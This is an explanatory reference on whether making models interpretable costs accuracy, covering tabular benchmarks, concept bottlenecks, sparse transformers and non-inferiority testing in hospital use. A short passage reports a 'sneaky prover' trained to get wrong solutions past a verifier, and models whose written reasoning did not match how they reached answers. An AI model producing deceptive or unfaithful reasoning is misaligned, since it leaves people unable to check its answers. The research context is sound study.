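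If many simple models are equally accurate, their explanations may differ. Breiman's regressions had nearly equal error but relied on different variables, and removing 2% or 3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same error. A readable model accurately shows how it reached its own prediction, but the patient might have received a different explanation from another model with the same accuracy.

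### What the benchmarks found

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular data sets. They tuned all the models extensively with cross-validation, which took 68,500 model runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data. This contradicts the belief that only opaque models can be highly accurate. But it rules out only a strict trade-off, so an opaque model could still be more accurate on a particular table, and 20 data sets are not many.

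Results were more uneven in a larger benchmark by researchers including Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp, which used 90 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. The opaque models were random forests, support vector machines and neural networks with one hidden layer. The readable models were decision trees, rule sets and logistic regressions, which the researchers limited to seven elements because people can hold only about that many in mind. The best opaque model beat the best readable one on 62 of the 90 data sets, or 69%. The difference was small on most of them and very large on a few, and on some data sets the readable model won clearly.

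INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, a popular account of the benchmark, misleadingly says that on almost 70% of the data sets, companies could use a readable model without sacrificing accuracy. Unless that figure includes data sets with small losses in accuracy, the article has it backwards.

The benchmark probably overstates how much accuracy must be lost to make a model readable, because its limit of seven elements is severe and it included no additive models with curves. But it may also understate the gap, because it left out boosted trees, which are often the strongest opaque models. The researchers also picked the best model of each kind by its score on the test data, which inflates both scores by an unknown amount.

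They also trained readable models on the best opaque model's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes, which takes a developer little extra work. These models did slightly better on average than readable models trained in the ordinary way, possibly because the opaque model had filtered out some noise. The gain came from data sets where the opaque model had outperformed the ordinary readable models. If the hospital's first readable model falls short, the hospital can also consider one trained this way.

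In all such benchmarks, researchers assume they know which models people can understand. A 2022 experiment on two public-policy problems tested this assumption by, for example, asking people to predict a model's output or name its most important feature. It found no direct trade-off between accuracy and understanding, but the supposedly readable models were no easier to understand. Giving people more information about a model sometimes made them perform worse. A hospital could therefore give up accuracy for a model that its doctors understand no better.

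Billa and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of readable models, covering 216 data sets, with nine methods for predicting quantities and seven for predicting categories. The comparison included no opaque reference model, so it can't measure the accuracy gap, but it does help the hospital choose its readable candidate. EBM predicted quantities best, closely followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. On yes-or-no outcomes, EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods were hard to tell apart.

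The researchers then tried to use a data set's properties, such as its size and the overlap between its classes, to predict which method would perform best. This worked fairly well when the outcome was a quantity and hardly at all when it was a category. Needing intensive care is a yes-or-no outcome, so the hospital has to try several readable models rather than pick one from a description of its data.

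### Additive models against pretrained tabular models

Opaque models for tabular data have recently become stronger. TabPFN is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and its developers trained version 2 in advance on about 100 million synthetic tables. It takes a new table's training rows together with the row to predict and produces an answer in a single pass. The hospital would not have to train or tune it, but no one could follow how it got from those rows to a patient's risk.

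Erickson and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard for such comparisons, which started with 51 data sets that they selected by hand from 1,053. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the leaderboard's ratings as of June 10, 2026. TabPFN-3, the latest version of TabPFN, was rated 1673, LightGBM 1433, EBM 1272 and linear models 962. By these ratings, EBM should lose to TabPFN-3 on about ten out of eleven data sets, lose to LightGBM on about five out of seven, and beat linear models on about six out of seven.

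*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, states that most algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data. That is now out of date as a description of which algorithms win, but it holds up better as a description of how much they win by, because Elo counts a win of 0.001 in AUC the same as a win of 0.1. Detailed results from Erickson and colleagues (2025) show how much the margins vary. In the selection below, higher AUC and lower error are better. CatBoost is another program for boosted trees, and all results are with tuning and averaging.

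| Data set | Measure | Linear model | EBM | CatBoost | TabPFN version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | AUC | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | not run |
| Good or bad customers | AUC | 0.736 | 0.748 | 0.744 | 0.743 |
| Fitness club | AUC | 0.818 | 0.812 | 0.811 | 0.817 |
| Marketing campaign | AUC | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.903 | 0.919 |
| Drug design | error | 0.937 | 0.853 | 0.771 | not run |
| Aircraft wing noise | error | 4.743 | 1.935 | 1.330 | 1.074 |

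On the first four data sets, which concern people's behaviour, the EBM is within about 0.01 of the best model shown. The reported uncertainty on three of them is between 0.01 and 0.02, so the order of the models in those rows means little. On wing noise, a physical measurement with presumably little randomness, the EBM's error is 80% higher than TabPFN's. This roughly fits Rudin's argument, but six data sets chosen to show the range can't confirm it.

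TabPFN's lead also depends on the kind of data. *Beyond IID* compared 11 models on 142 data sets, many of which call for a split by time or by group. Pretrained models led on small tables and on those where a random split was appropriate. They were competitive on data split by time, up to 100,000 training rows. They did worse than boosted trees and conventional neural networks on grouped data, where the test cases come from people or places absent from training.

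They also lost on the largest tables, but that finding is less certain because the researchers did not run two of the three pretrained models on tables with more than 100,000 training rows. They substituted the results of an untuned random forest. The benchmark did not include EBM, so it doesn't show how an additive model would compare at a new hospital.

### Why an average does not settle one deployment

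Erickson and colleagues also measure the size of the accuracy gap with what they call improvability, the percentage by which the best model's error on a data set is lower than a given model's. For AUC, they count the error as 1 minus the AUC. On the original 2025 leaderboard, EBM's average improvability was 14.4%, against 8.3% for LightGBM and 30.6% for linear models. But the best model's error was only about 1.5% lower than EBM's on the credit data and about 44% lower on wing noise. A lender who relied on EBM's average would therefore overestimate the loss of accuracy about tenfold, while an aircraft engineer would underestimate it about threefold.

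The average also depends on which data sets the researchers included. Erickson and colleagues left out tables that needed a split by time or by patient, which would probably exclude the ward data. They also used each table's features as provided, so the leaderboard doesn't reflect gains from improving the data, like those Rudin's team made in its work on New York's power grid.

The hospital cares about the accuracy gap between its own reference model and the replacement, but the reference model may be much less accurate than the best models available. If the hospital runs a random forest installed years ago, a carefully tuned EBM might beat it. This would be a good reason to replace the forest, but it wouldn't show that choosing a readable model loses no accuracy, because LightGBM or TabPFN might have improved the predictions even more. The hospital should include at least one of them in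 the comparison to see how much accuracy is available.

How much an accuracy gap matters also depends on how the model will be used. A loss of 0.01 in AUC may be trivial for a marketing campaign but serious when the model helps to allocate kidneys. Deciding whether a measured difference is more than chance, and small enough to accept, requires a test with a margin fixed in advance.

If a gap appears, comparing models from simple to complex can show where it comes from. Suppose that on the ward data logistic regression has an AUC of 0.80, an additive model without pairs 0.84, one with ten pairs 0.85, and boosted trees 0.88. Of the 0.08 difference between logistic regression and boosted trees, curves account for 0.04 and pairs for 0.01. The remaining 0.03 may come from pairs that the algorithm missed or from combinations of three or more features. The developer can test the first possibility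 by allowing more pairs or choosing them differently. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using a pretrained tabular model to choose the pairs. If more pairs don't help, a doctor may recognise the missing combination and suggest a feature for it, such as heart rate divided by blood pressure, which the additive model can fit with a single curve.

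## What interpretable components cost neural networks

A doctor can suggest a better feature for a table of measurements, but not for the pixels of an X-ray, so the hospital's scan model has to remain a neural network with a built-in explanation mechanism. Some developers rebuild only the last stages of an existing network, as in AsymMirai, a simplified version of a breast cancer model. Others compute the whole prediction from named concepts, or force most of the network's internal values to zero. How much accuracy the model loses depends on how much useful information the mechanism blocks and how much harder it makes the network to train.

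### From image to concepts to label

A concept bottleneck divides a network into two parts. The first turns an image x into scores c for a list of concepts that people chose in advance. The second computes the label y from those scores alone:

x → c = g(x) → y = f(c).

Training needs images with two kinds of label: the outcome, and whether each concept is present. It also uses two losses, which are measures of error that training tries to reduce. The concept loss measures how far the scores are from the concept labels, and the prediction loss measures how far the final output is from the outcome. A developer who trains both parts together minimises

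prediction loss + λ × concept loss,

where a larger λ keeps the scores closer to their names. Joint training lets the prediction loss adjust the scores, which can improve accuracy but can also cause leakage, meaning that the scores carry information about the answer that isn't part of what their names mean. Training the two parts separately prevents the prediction loss from adjusting the scores.

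Suppose the hospital's model predicts which patients need urgent treatment, using three concepts: a clouded patch in the lung, fluid around the lung, and an enlarged heart. Its second part is a weighted sum:

score = −3 + 4 × patch + 2 × fluid + 1 × heart.

For one patient, the concept scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The total is 2.3, which corresponds to a probability of 91%. A doctor sees on the X-ray that the "patch" is the shadow of a dressing on the patient's chest. Without retraining the model, the doctor sets that concept to 0, which lowers the total to −1.3 and the probability to 21%.

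In the simplest design, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged. If the same shadow also raised the fluid score, the doctor has to notice and correct that too. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such designs, describes a version that learns how concepts tend to occur together, so that correcting one can also adjust the others.

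### What a missing concept costs

Suppose that urgent treatment also depends on a pocket of air outside the lung, and the list of concepts omits it. Take 200 patients with identical values for the three listed concepts. Of the 100 with an air pocket, 90 need urgent treatment, compared with 20 of the 100 without one. A network that uses the whole image can give these groups probabilities of 90% and 20%. A strict bottleneck has to give all 200 patients the same probability, and the most accurate single probability is the average, 55%.

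If the hospital treats everyone above 50% as urgent, the unrestricted network classifies 170 of the 200 patients correctly (85%). The bottleneck marks all 200 as urgent, which is correct for 110 of them (55%).

The same loss of information appears in log loss, the usual measure for language models as well. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A perfect model scores 0, and guessing 50% every time scores 0.693. On these patients the unrestricted network scores 0.41 and the bottleneck 0.69, hardly better than tossing a coin. More training images wouldn't help. In general, the lowest achievable log loss rises by

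I(Y; X | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | X),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome Y once the concept values C, or the whole image X, are known. If the concepts capture everything in the image that bears on the outcome, the difference is zero.

Some researchers therefore deny that interpretability has to reduce accuracy. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, call the trade-off "an artefact of model design". They require a model to use concepts with the meanings people give them, to give the same output whenever the concepts have the same values, and to combine concepts in ways a person has time to follow. They argue that a model can meet such conditions and still represent any function, and they report language models built this way that performed as well as equivalent opaque ones.

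The air pocket example fits part of this argument, since adding one concept would recover all the lost accuracy. But somebody has to think of that concept and label it in thousands of images. Radiologists may have no name for some of what a network uses, and a list of concepts that covers everything could be too long to follow. A hospital that can't find the right concepts loses accuracy even if a better design exists in principle.

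### Concept embeddings and unnamed channels

One repair is to replace each concept's single score with a vector, a list of numbers. In a concept embedding model, the network computes two vectors from the image for each concept, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and mixes them according to the probability p that the concept is present:

v = p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻.

The second part of the network receives these vectors instead of the scores. Patients with and without an air pocket can now have different vectors for "clouded patch", so the model can tell them apart and recover some or all of the lost accuracy. However, the doctor sees a "clouded patch" score of 0.9 for both patients and gets two different predictions, because the vectors differ in coordinates that have no names. The doctor can still set p to 0, but the model then uses v⁻, which also comes from the image and may contain the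 same unnamed information.

Another repair keeps the scores unchanged and adds an unnamed channel z, so that the prediction becomes y = f(c, z). The channel can carry information about the air pocket, but it can also carry information about the clouded patch, in which case setting the patch score to 0 would have little effect. Developers try to prevent this by training a second network to predict the concepts from z and penalising the main network when those predictions are accurate. They can also penalise the model for relying on z when the named concepts would be enough.

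For a doctor who needs to correct predictions, the unnamed channel is the safer repair if its contribution is added to those of the named concepts. The screen can then show, for example, that the named concepts contributed 2.3 points and the unnamed channel 0.4. If the unnamed channel contributed 4 points instead, the doctor would know that most of the prediction had no explanation. The doctor can't see this with a concept embedding, because the unnamed information is mixed into the vectors of the named concepts.

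A developer can also name the features after training finds them. This removes the need for concept labels, but some features may have no sensible name.

### Steerling-8B and its 33,000 concepts

The list of concepts in a language model can be very long. The company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and described it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The model has a layer of 33,732 named concepts, which range from topics in physics to tones of voice.

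Because nobody could label that many concepts by hand, Guide Labs had an existing language model tag 44 million short passages, grouped the resulting 500 million tags into concepts, and trained a small annotator model to label the rest of the training text. It then showed nine people only the most characteristic words for each of 100 concepts. In 55% of their responses they found a recognisable concept, and in 17% they found the words incoherent or noisy. When people rated possible names without knowing who had written them, the machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and the human-written ones 3.50. So the machine-written names fit the words about as well as human-written ones, but a substantial minority of the concepts may not be clear ideas.

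To choose a word, the model gives each candidate an output score, which divides into three parts:

output score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual.

There are 101,196 unnamed concepts, three times as many as named ones. The residual is whatever remains after subtracting both groups from the network's internal state, so the parts add up exactly even if the concepts are meaningless. Guide Labs acknowledges that such a sum can be exact but "practically vacuous" if the residual accounts for most of the prediction.

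To prevent this, Guide Labs randomly dropped parts of the residual during training so that the model would learn not to depend on it. By the company's measure, concepts supplied 88% of the output score's total magnitude in the base model and 89% after training to follow instructions. But this measure counts both named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show that 89% of a prediction has a readable explanation. When Guide Labs tried removing the residual entirely, the model's performance fell enough that the company restored it. The model still had the missing-concept problem, even with more than 130,000 concepts.

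The layer makes up about 4% of the model's parameters. Guide Labs calculates that the same layer would make up less than 1% of the parameters in the largest models. In a model with 10 million parameters, it makes up about 89%.

To find out whether the cost grows with size, Guide Labs trained many smaller models with and without the concept layer. It tested ordinary language models, which predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and diffusion models like Steerling-8B, which fill in masked tokens. It then fitted curves of the form

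loss ∝ C^α,

where C is the computing power used in training. The exponent α went from −0.060 to −0.070 when the layer was added to ordinary models, and from −0.053 to −0.072 in diffusion models. Guide Labs describes the change as a small, fixed offset for each type of model and concludes that the cost of interpretability does not grow with scale.

The more negative exponents mean that loss fell slightly faster in the models with concepts. Guide Labs attributes this partly to the concept layer overloading the smallest models, a burden that shrinks as models grow and so makes the curve look steeper. An exponent describes how fast loss falls, not how high it is, so the offset can't be read as a number of lost accuracy points. The largest experiment with concepts used about 250 times less compute than Steerling-8B. The fitted curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss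 was 2.72, so the prediction was fairly good for such a large extrapolation, though optimistic.

On seven benchmarks, the base version of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, about 6 points, or 11%, below the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size. Guide Labs says those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B beat LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B and was furthest behind OLMo 2 7B, which scored 67.3%. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, 26% below the 45.4% average of five comparable models.

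Some of Steerling-8B's deficit in these figures would probably exist without the concept layer, because the other models had more compute, different data and different training methods. Guide Labs also made mistakes that had little to do with concepts. It masked too much of the text late in training, and the model lost about a quarter of its best score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. The training data contained too little mathematics and code. A further training run repaired much of this damage. To isolate the effect of the concept layer at full size, Guide Labs would need an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without it.

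### Sparse features and sparse weights

Steerling-8B's explanations cover only the last step of its calculation, from concepts to output. The layers that produce the concept scores remain opaque. Other developers try to make the inside of the network easier to interpret, which involves larger trade-offs.

A standard network seems to represent more features than it has internal dimensions, so each internal value helps represent many unrelated features. The ParityTransformer addresses this by putting a sparse bottleneck in every layer, before the feed-forward block, which processes each token's representation separately. The bottleneck has a very large number of possible features, but only a few can be active at once, and the feed-forward block receives only those.

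Storing a direction for every possible feature would take a great deal of memory. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by computing each direction from the feature's number, as a pattern of plus and minus signs. Any two patterns are nearly perpendicular, which limits interference between features. With this method, training took 1.2 to 2.1 times as long per token as in an ordinary (dense) model without the bottleneck. Similar layers that stored their directions took 3 to 16 times as long, where they fitted in memory at all.

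A ParityTransformer takes longer to train on each token and also needs more tokens. One with 1.3 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.808 after 20 billion tokens, while a dense model of the same design reached 2.828 after only 3.0 billion. The ParityTransformer therefore needed 6.7 times as much text to reach a similar loss. Multiplying this by the extra time per token gives about 8 times the training time for the fastest version, and Mack and colleagues give a range of 8 to 14 times. Smaller ParityTransformers needed 9.4 times as much text.

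The features come without names, so someone has to work out what each one means. On an automatic test of how well short descriptions fit the features, the ParityTransformer scored 0.80. Two kinds of sparse autoencoder, which look for similar features in a finished network, scored 0.86 and 0.89. But changing a few ParityTransformer features flipped the model's answers more often than changing the same number of autoencoder features. The extra training compute seems to produce features that the model actually uses, but not features that are easier to describe. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, stays dense.

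Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI went further and made the connections sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every weight matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

In each model, they then looked for the smallest circuit (set of nodes and connections) that could perform a simple task, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. Averaged over 20 tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss (average error in predicting code). The quotation mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One node detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether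 it is single or double, and an attention step copies this information to the end of the text.

Researchers can find a fault in a small circuit before anyone sees it happen. One circuit tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the list wrongly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Interpreting each circuit took a researcher about a day of work, even though the team had picked circuits that looked simple.

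A sparse model, in which most weights are zero, needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. A developer can accept a less capable model instead. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* explains that setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Making the model larger improves the trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models to match the best dense ones.

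Weight-sparse models may be readable beyond a few chosen circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. This makes weight-sparse models useful for research into how networks work, but a company that needed a language model for its customers would be unlikely to pay a hundred times as much for a weight-sparse one.

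| Design | What a person can read | Comparison | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | Contributions of named concepts to each output, beside an unnamed remainder | Benchmark average against models trained with 2 to 16 times the compute | 51.6% against 57.8% |
| ParityTransformer, 1.3 billion parameters | Sparse features entering each feed-forward block, named afterwards | Nearly equal loss: 2.808 against 2.828 | 8 to 14 times the training cost |
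| Weight-sparse transformers | Small circuits for simple tasks | Comparable ability | 100 to 1,000 times the compute, in training and use |

### Models trained to write checkable reasons

A language model can also give its reasons in ordinary sentences without any change to its architecture, but its training affects how useful those reasons are. In 2024, OpenAI researchers found that a model trained only to reach correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems wrote solutions that were harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those from a less optimised model.

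The researchers responded with a "prover-verifier game". A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, plays two roles. The helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover is rewarded for wrong ones that it accepts. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the game repeats. Over the rounds, people became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions. However, the helpful prover gained less accuracy than a model trained on correctness alone, a shortfall the researchers called a "legibility tax".

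Later researchers proposed avoiding this loss of accuracy by using two models. The first learns only to solve the problem, and the second rewrites the solution so that it is easy to check, without changing the answer. The rewritten reasoning is a post-hoc explanation, however, because the first model reached its answer without it. Readers can use it to check whether the answer is right, which is often enough in mathematics, but it is weaker evidence of how the model reached that answer.

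In reasoning models released since late 2024, written steps usually raise accuracy on hard problems but make answers longer and more expensive. The accuracy gain is the opposite of the 2024 result, because the steps serve mainly to reach the answer, not to help a reader check it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites several studies in which models wrote plausible steps that did not match how they had reached their answers. A lender therefore couldn't assume that the reasons given in such steps were the ones that led to a refusal.

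### Equal compute or equal accuracy

The figures in the table can't be ranked directly because they measure different things. A developer can give both models the same compute and measure how much accuracy the modified one loses, or keep training the modified model until it matches the opaque one and measure the extra compute. The benchmark comparison for Steerling-8B does neither, since the models differ in both compute and accuracy.

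The same disadvantage can look large when measured in compute and small when measured in loss. Guide Labs fitted a curve to its ordinary language models in which loss is proportional to C^(−0.060), where C is compute. If the modified model's curve has the same slope, and the model needs k times as much compute to reach the same loss, then its loss at equal compute will be k^0.060 times as high.

| Extra compute at equal loss | Higher loss at equal compute |
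|---|---|
| 1.18 times | 1% |
| 8 times | 13% |
| 14 times | 17% |
| 100 times | 32% |
| 1,000 times | 51% |

If the modified model's loss is only 1% higher, the opaque model could therefore have reached the same loss with about 85% (1/1.18) of the compute. On the same rough assumptions, a dense model given eight times the compute of the one that reached a loss of 2.828 might have reached about 2.5. This would have raised the typical probability it assigned to the correct next token from 6% to 8%. Mack and colleagues matched the models' losses, so their results show the extra compute but not this difference in performance.

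Losses from different projects aren't comparable. Steerling-8B's loss of 2.72 doesn't show that it predicts text better than the ParityTransformer, at 2.81, because the models divide text into different tokens and were tested on different text. For diffusion models, developers can only estimate a bound on the loss. Guide Labs tried four ways of estimating it on the same models, and the results differed by up to 1.0, far more than the gaps at issue in most of these comparisons.

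The total should also include the work of labeling the concepts used in explanations. Training Steerling-8B took about 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Running a 0.6-billion-parameter annotator over 1.5 trillion tokens takes roughly 2 × 0.6 billion × 1.5 trillion, or 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, which adds about 2%. If people have to label the concepts, the labels may cost more than the training.

The compute needed to run a model matters separately from the compute needed to train it. A bank that trains a model once and uses it millions of times can accept a large increase in training compute more easily than a small increase for every prediction. Steerling-8B's concept layer adds little compute to training or prediction, while weight-sparse transformers require a lot for both.

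For the hospital's scan model, compute probably matters least. Training a network on a few thousand X-rays takes little of it, but the hospital can't produce 6.7 times as many patients to match an opaque model's accuracy. It should compare the models on the same scans and count the radiologists' time. If they spend 200 hours marking concepts for the bottleneck, the opaque model's developer should also get 200 hours of their time, perhaps to correct wrong outcome labels.

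## Testing whether the modified model is accurate enough

The hospital can measure the accuracy gap by scoring both models on the same patients, but a different sample would have given a somewhat different gap. The hospital needs to know how large the true loss of accuracy could be, and whether it could accept a loss of that size.

### Why "no significant difference" proves little

Finding no significant difference between two models in an ordinary significance test doesn't show that they are equally accurate, though developers often conclude that it does. Suppose the hospital tests its two models on 200 patients. The reference model alone is right about 12 of them, and the modified model alone is right about 6 others, so the modified model's accuracy is 3 percentage points lower. If the models were equally accurate, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 24% of the time,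 so the difference isn't significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −7.1 to +1.1 points, so the modified model could be slightly better, or it could be wrong about seven more patients in every hundred.

A significance test assumes that the models are equally accurate and measures the evidence against that assumption. A small sample rarely provides enough evidence to reject it, so a study with few patients will usually find "no significant difference" even if the models differ. A larger sample can't prove that the models are equal either, because, as *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* explains, proving that a difference is exactly zero would take an unbiased estimate with infinite precision. But enough data can rule out differences larger than a chosen size.

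May, Guillerman and colleagues (2018), in *Unfounded conclusions of equivalence in diagnostic accuracy studies*, call this fallacy "pervasive" in the abstracts of paediatric radiology studies. Investigators often declared two techniques equivalent or similar because they found no significant difference between them, even though they had used the wrong method or too few cases to test for equivalence or similarity.

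### Testing against a margin

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before the test, the hospital fixes a margin M, the largest loss of accuracy it would accept. Let D be the modified model's accuracy minus the reference model's. The test starts from the assumption that the loss is too large,

H₀: D ≤ −M,

and the hospital rejects this assumption only if the whole 95% confidence interval for D lies above −M. A model whose true loss is exactly M then has about a 2.5% chance of passing. A small sample now works against the developer, because it produces a wide interval that is likely to extend below −M.

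The following invented results cover 5,000 cases.

| | Reference model right | Reference model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Modified model right | 4,200 | 180 |
| Modified model wrong | 220 | 400 |

The reference model is right about 88.4% of the cases and the modified model about 87.6%, so D is −0.8 points. The 4,600 cases that both models get right or both get wrong don't favour either model. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 400 discordant cases, which exactly one model gets right. If the models were equally accurate, these cases should split about evenly, like coin tosses. With b = 180 and c = 220, the test statistic is

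(b − c)² / (b + c) = 1,600 / 400 = 4.0,

which gives a p-value of 0.046. The modified model is significantly worse by the usual 5% standard, but only just: a more cautious version of the test, with a continuity correction, gives 0.051.

The confidence interval comes from the same counts, with n = 5,000:

D ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The interval runs from −1.58 to −0.02 points. If the hospital had set a margin of 2 points, the modified model would pass, because its loss of accuracy, though statistically significant, would be small enough to accept. With a margin of 1 point, the model would fail, but that wouldn't prove that the true loss is more than 1 point, because the interval also contains smaller losses. The hospital could then test more cases or keep the reference model.

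If a hospital chose its margin after seeing this interval, it could choose 2 points and pass the model. It should therefore write down the margin, the measure of accuracy and the rule for selecting test cases before testing the model.

Testing both models on the same cases also makes the interval much narrower, because some samples contain more difficult patients than others, and with shared cases this affects both models alike. If the hospital had tested each model on a different 5,000 patients and got the same two accuracies, the interval would have run from −2.1 to +0.5 points, and the modified model would have failed even the 2-point margin.

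A study can report both McNemar's test and a non-inferiority test because they test for different things. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* compared an AI system with clinicians reading the same heart tracings for signs of a heart attack. The researchers used McNemar's test on the discordant cases. For non-inferiority, they required the lower end of the 95% interval to be above −5 points for both sensitivity (the share of people with the condition that a test detects) and specificity (the share of people without it that the test clears).

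### The same test for AUC

McNemar's test requires predictions that are either right or wrong, so it can't compare AUCs. AUC depends on how a model orders pairs of patients, and the pairs aren't independent because each patient belongs to many of them. DeLong's test accounts for this by calculating a value for each patient. For a patient who had the event, the value is the share of event-free patients whom the model ranked lower. For an event-free patient, it is the share of patients with the event whom the model ranked higher. The average value in either group equals the AUC.

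To compare two models, the developer subtracts one model's values from the other's, patient by patient. If these differences have variance V₁ among the m patients with the event and V₀ among the n patients without it, the standard error of the AUC difference is

√(V₁/m + V₀/n).

For the ten ward patients from the start of this reference, the opaque model had an AUC of 0.96 and the modified model 0.88. The differences for the four patients with the event are 0, 0, −1/6 and −1/6. For the six without it, they are −1/4 twice and 0 four times. Both sets average −0.083, which is the difference in AUC. The standard error is 0.071, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.22 to +0.06. Ten patients are far too few for the approximation to be reliable, but the calculation is the same for larger samples. For a non-inferiority test, the hospital compares the lower end of the interval with a margin in AUC.

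### Justifying the margin by harm

*Equivalence and noninferiority trials* defines the margin as the largest clinically acceptable difference and says researchers should justify it in advance. *Non-Inferiority Trials*, a systematic review, found that nearly all the trials it examined stated a margin, but only about half gave a reason for its size.

Custom is a weak reason for allowing a particular loss of accuracy. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*, which tested a breast-screening system on UK data, notes that such studies have traditionally allowed a loss of 10 percentage points. It chose 5 because a loss of 10 would matter more to patients, and concedes that even 5 might be too large. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* also used 5 points, which the trial's management group had agreed before the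 study began.

The margin is easier to judge when converted into numbers of people. Suppose a screening programme sees 100,000 women, of whom 1,000 have cancer. Losing 5 points of sensitivity would mean missing 50 more cancers, while losing 5 points of specificity would mean calling back 4,950 more women without cancer. These harms are so different that the programme should set a separate margin for each. A margin on overall accuracy would treat them as equally bad.

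The hospital can then compare the harm with the expected benefit. If 400 ward patients deteriorate each year, a loss of 1 percentage point in sensitivity means the model misses four more of them. That may be worth accepting if the displayed reasons help doctors catch at least four patients a year they would otherwise have missed. If the hospital has no evidence of such a benefit, it has little reason to accept any loss.

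The largest acceptable margin depends on the tool that the hospital would otherwise use. In drug trials, the margin should be smaller than the lower confidence limit of the standard treatment's advantage over a placebo. Otherwise, a "non-inferior" drug might be no better than the placebo. Suppose that the opaque model detects 6 percentage points more of the deteriorating patients than the nurses' paper score does, with a confidence interval from 4 to 8. With a margin of 5 points, the hospital could replace the opaque model with a modified model that detects fewer of these patients than the paper score does, because the opaque model's true advantage might be only 4 points.

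### How many cases the test needs

The smaller the margin, the more cases the hospital needs. If the two models are in fact equally accurate, the number that gives the modified model an 80% chance of passing is roughly

n = 7.84 × discordant share / margin².

The discordant share is the proportion of cases that exactly one model gets right. The constant 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and 0.84 from the 80% chance of passing. With a discordant share of 8% and a margin of 1 point, the hospital needs 7.84 × 0.08 / 0.01² = 6,272 cases. With 5,000 cases, as in the example above, an equally accurate model would have had about a 70% chance of passing.

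Doubling the margin to 2 points cuts the requirement to 1,568 cases. If the hospital expects the modified model to be slightly worse, it should subtract the expected loss from the margin in the formula. With an expected loss of 0.5 points and a margin of 1, it needs 25,088 cases. The test needs fewer cases when the modified model seldom disagrees with its reference.

The formula gives only the number of cases that the measure uses, which for sensitivity are the patients who deteriorated. If 5% of ward patients deteriorate, finding 6,272 who do requires about 125,000 patients in total, more than most hospitals could collect. A 5-point margin needs only 251 deteriorating patients, or about 5,000 in total. This may help explain why wide margins are popular, but a loss of accuracy is just as harmful when cases are scarce. *Hypothesis testing in noninferiority and equivalence MRMC ROC studies*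 gives similar calculations for studies in which several doctors read the same scans.

### How AsymMirai simplifies Mirai

Mirai is an opaque neural network that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years from a screening mammogram. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) replaced part of it with a calculation that people can follow. Their paper, *AsymMirai*, published in *Radiology*, compares Mirai with the modified version in unusual detail. Rudin, the critic of the supposed trade-off, is one of the senior authors.

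A screening examination consists of four images, two of each breast from different angles. Both models use the same kind of image network to turn each image into a grid of numerical features. Mirai then feeds the features to a transformer, which combines them in ways nobody can follow and produces a separate risk for each of the five years. AsymMirai leaves out the transformer and compares the left breast with the right.

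The idea came from an experiment on Mirai in which the researchers replaced the images of one breast with mirror images of the other. Mirai then consistently predicted a low risk, even when the duplicated breast had a lesion that needed attention. Mirai evidently relied heavily on differences between the two sides.

For each of the two angles, AsymMirai subtracts the left breast's features from the right breast's at matching locations and turns the result into an asymmetry score for each location. It keeps the highest score for each angle. The risk score is the average of the two:

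R = ½ (highest asymmetry from the first angle + highest asymmetry from the second).

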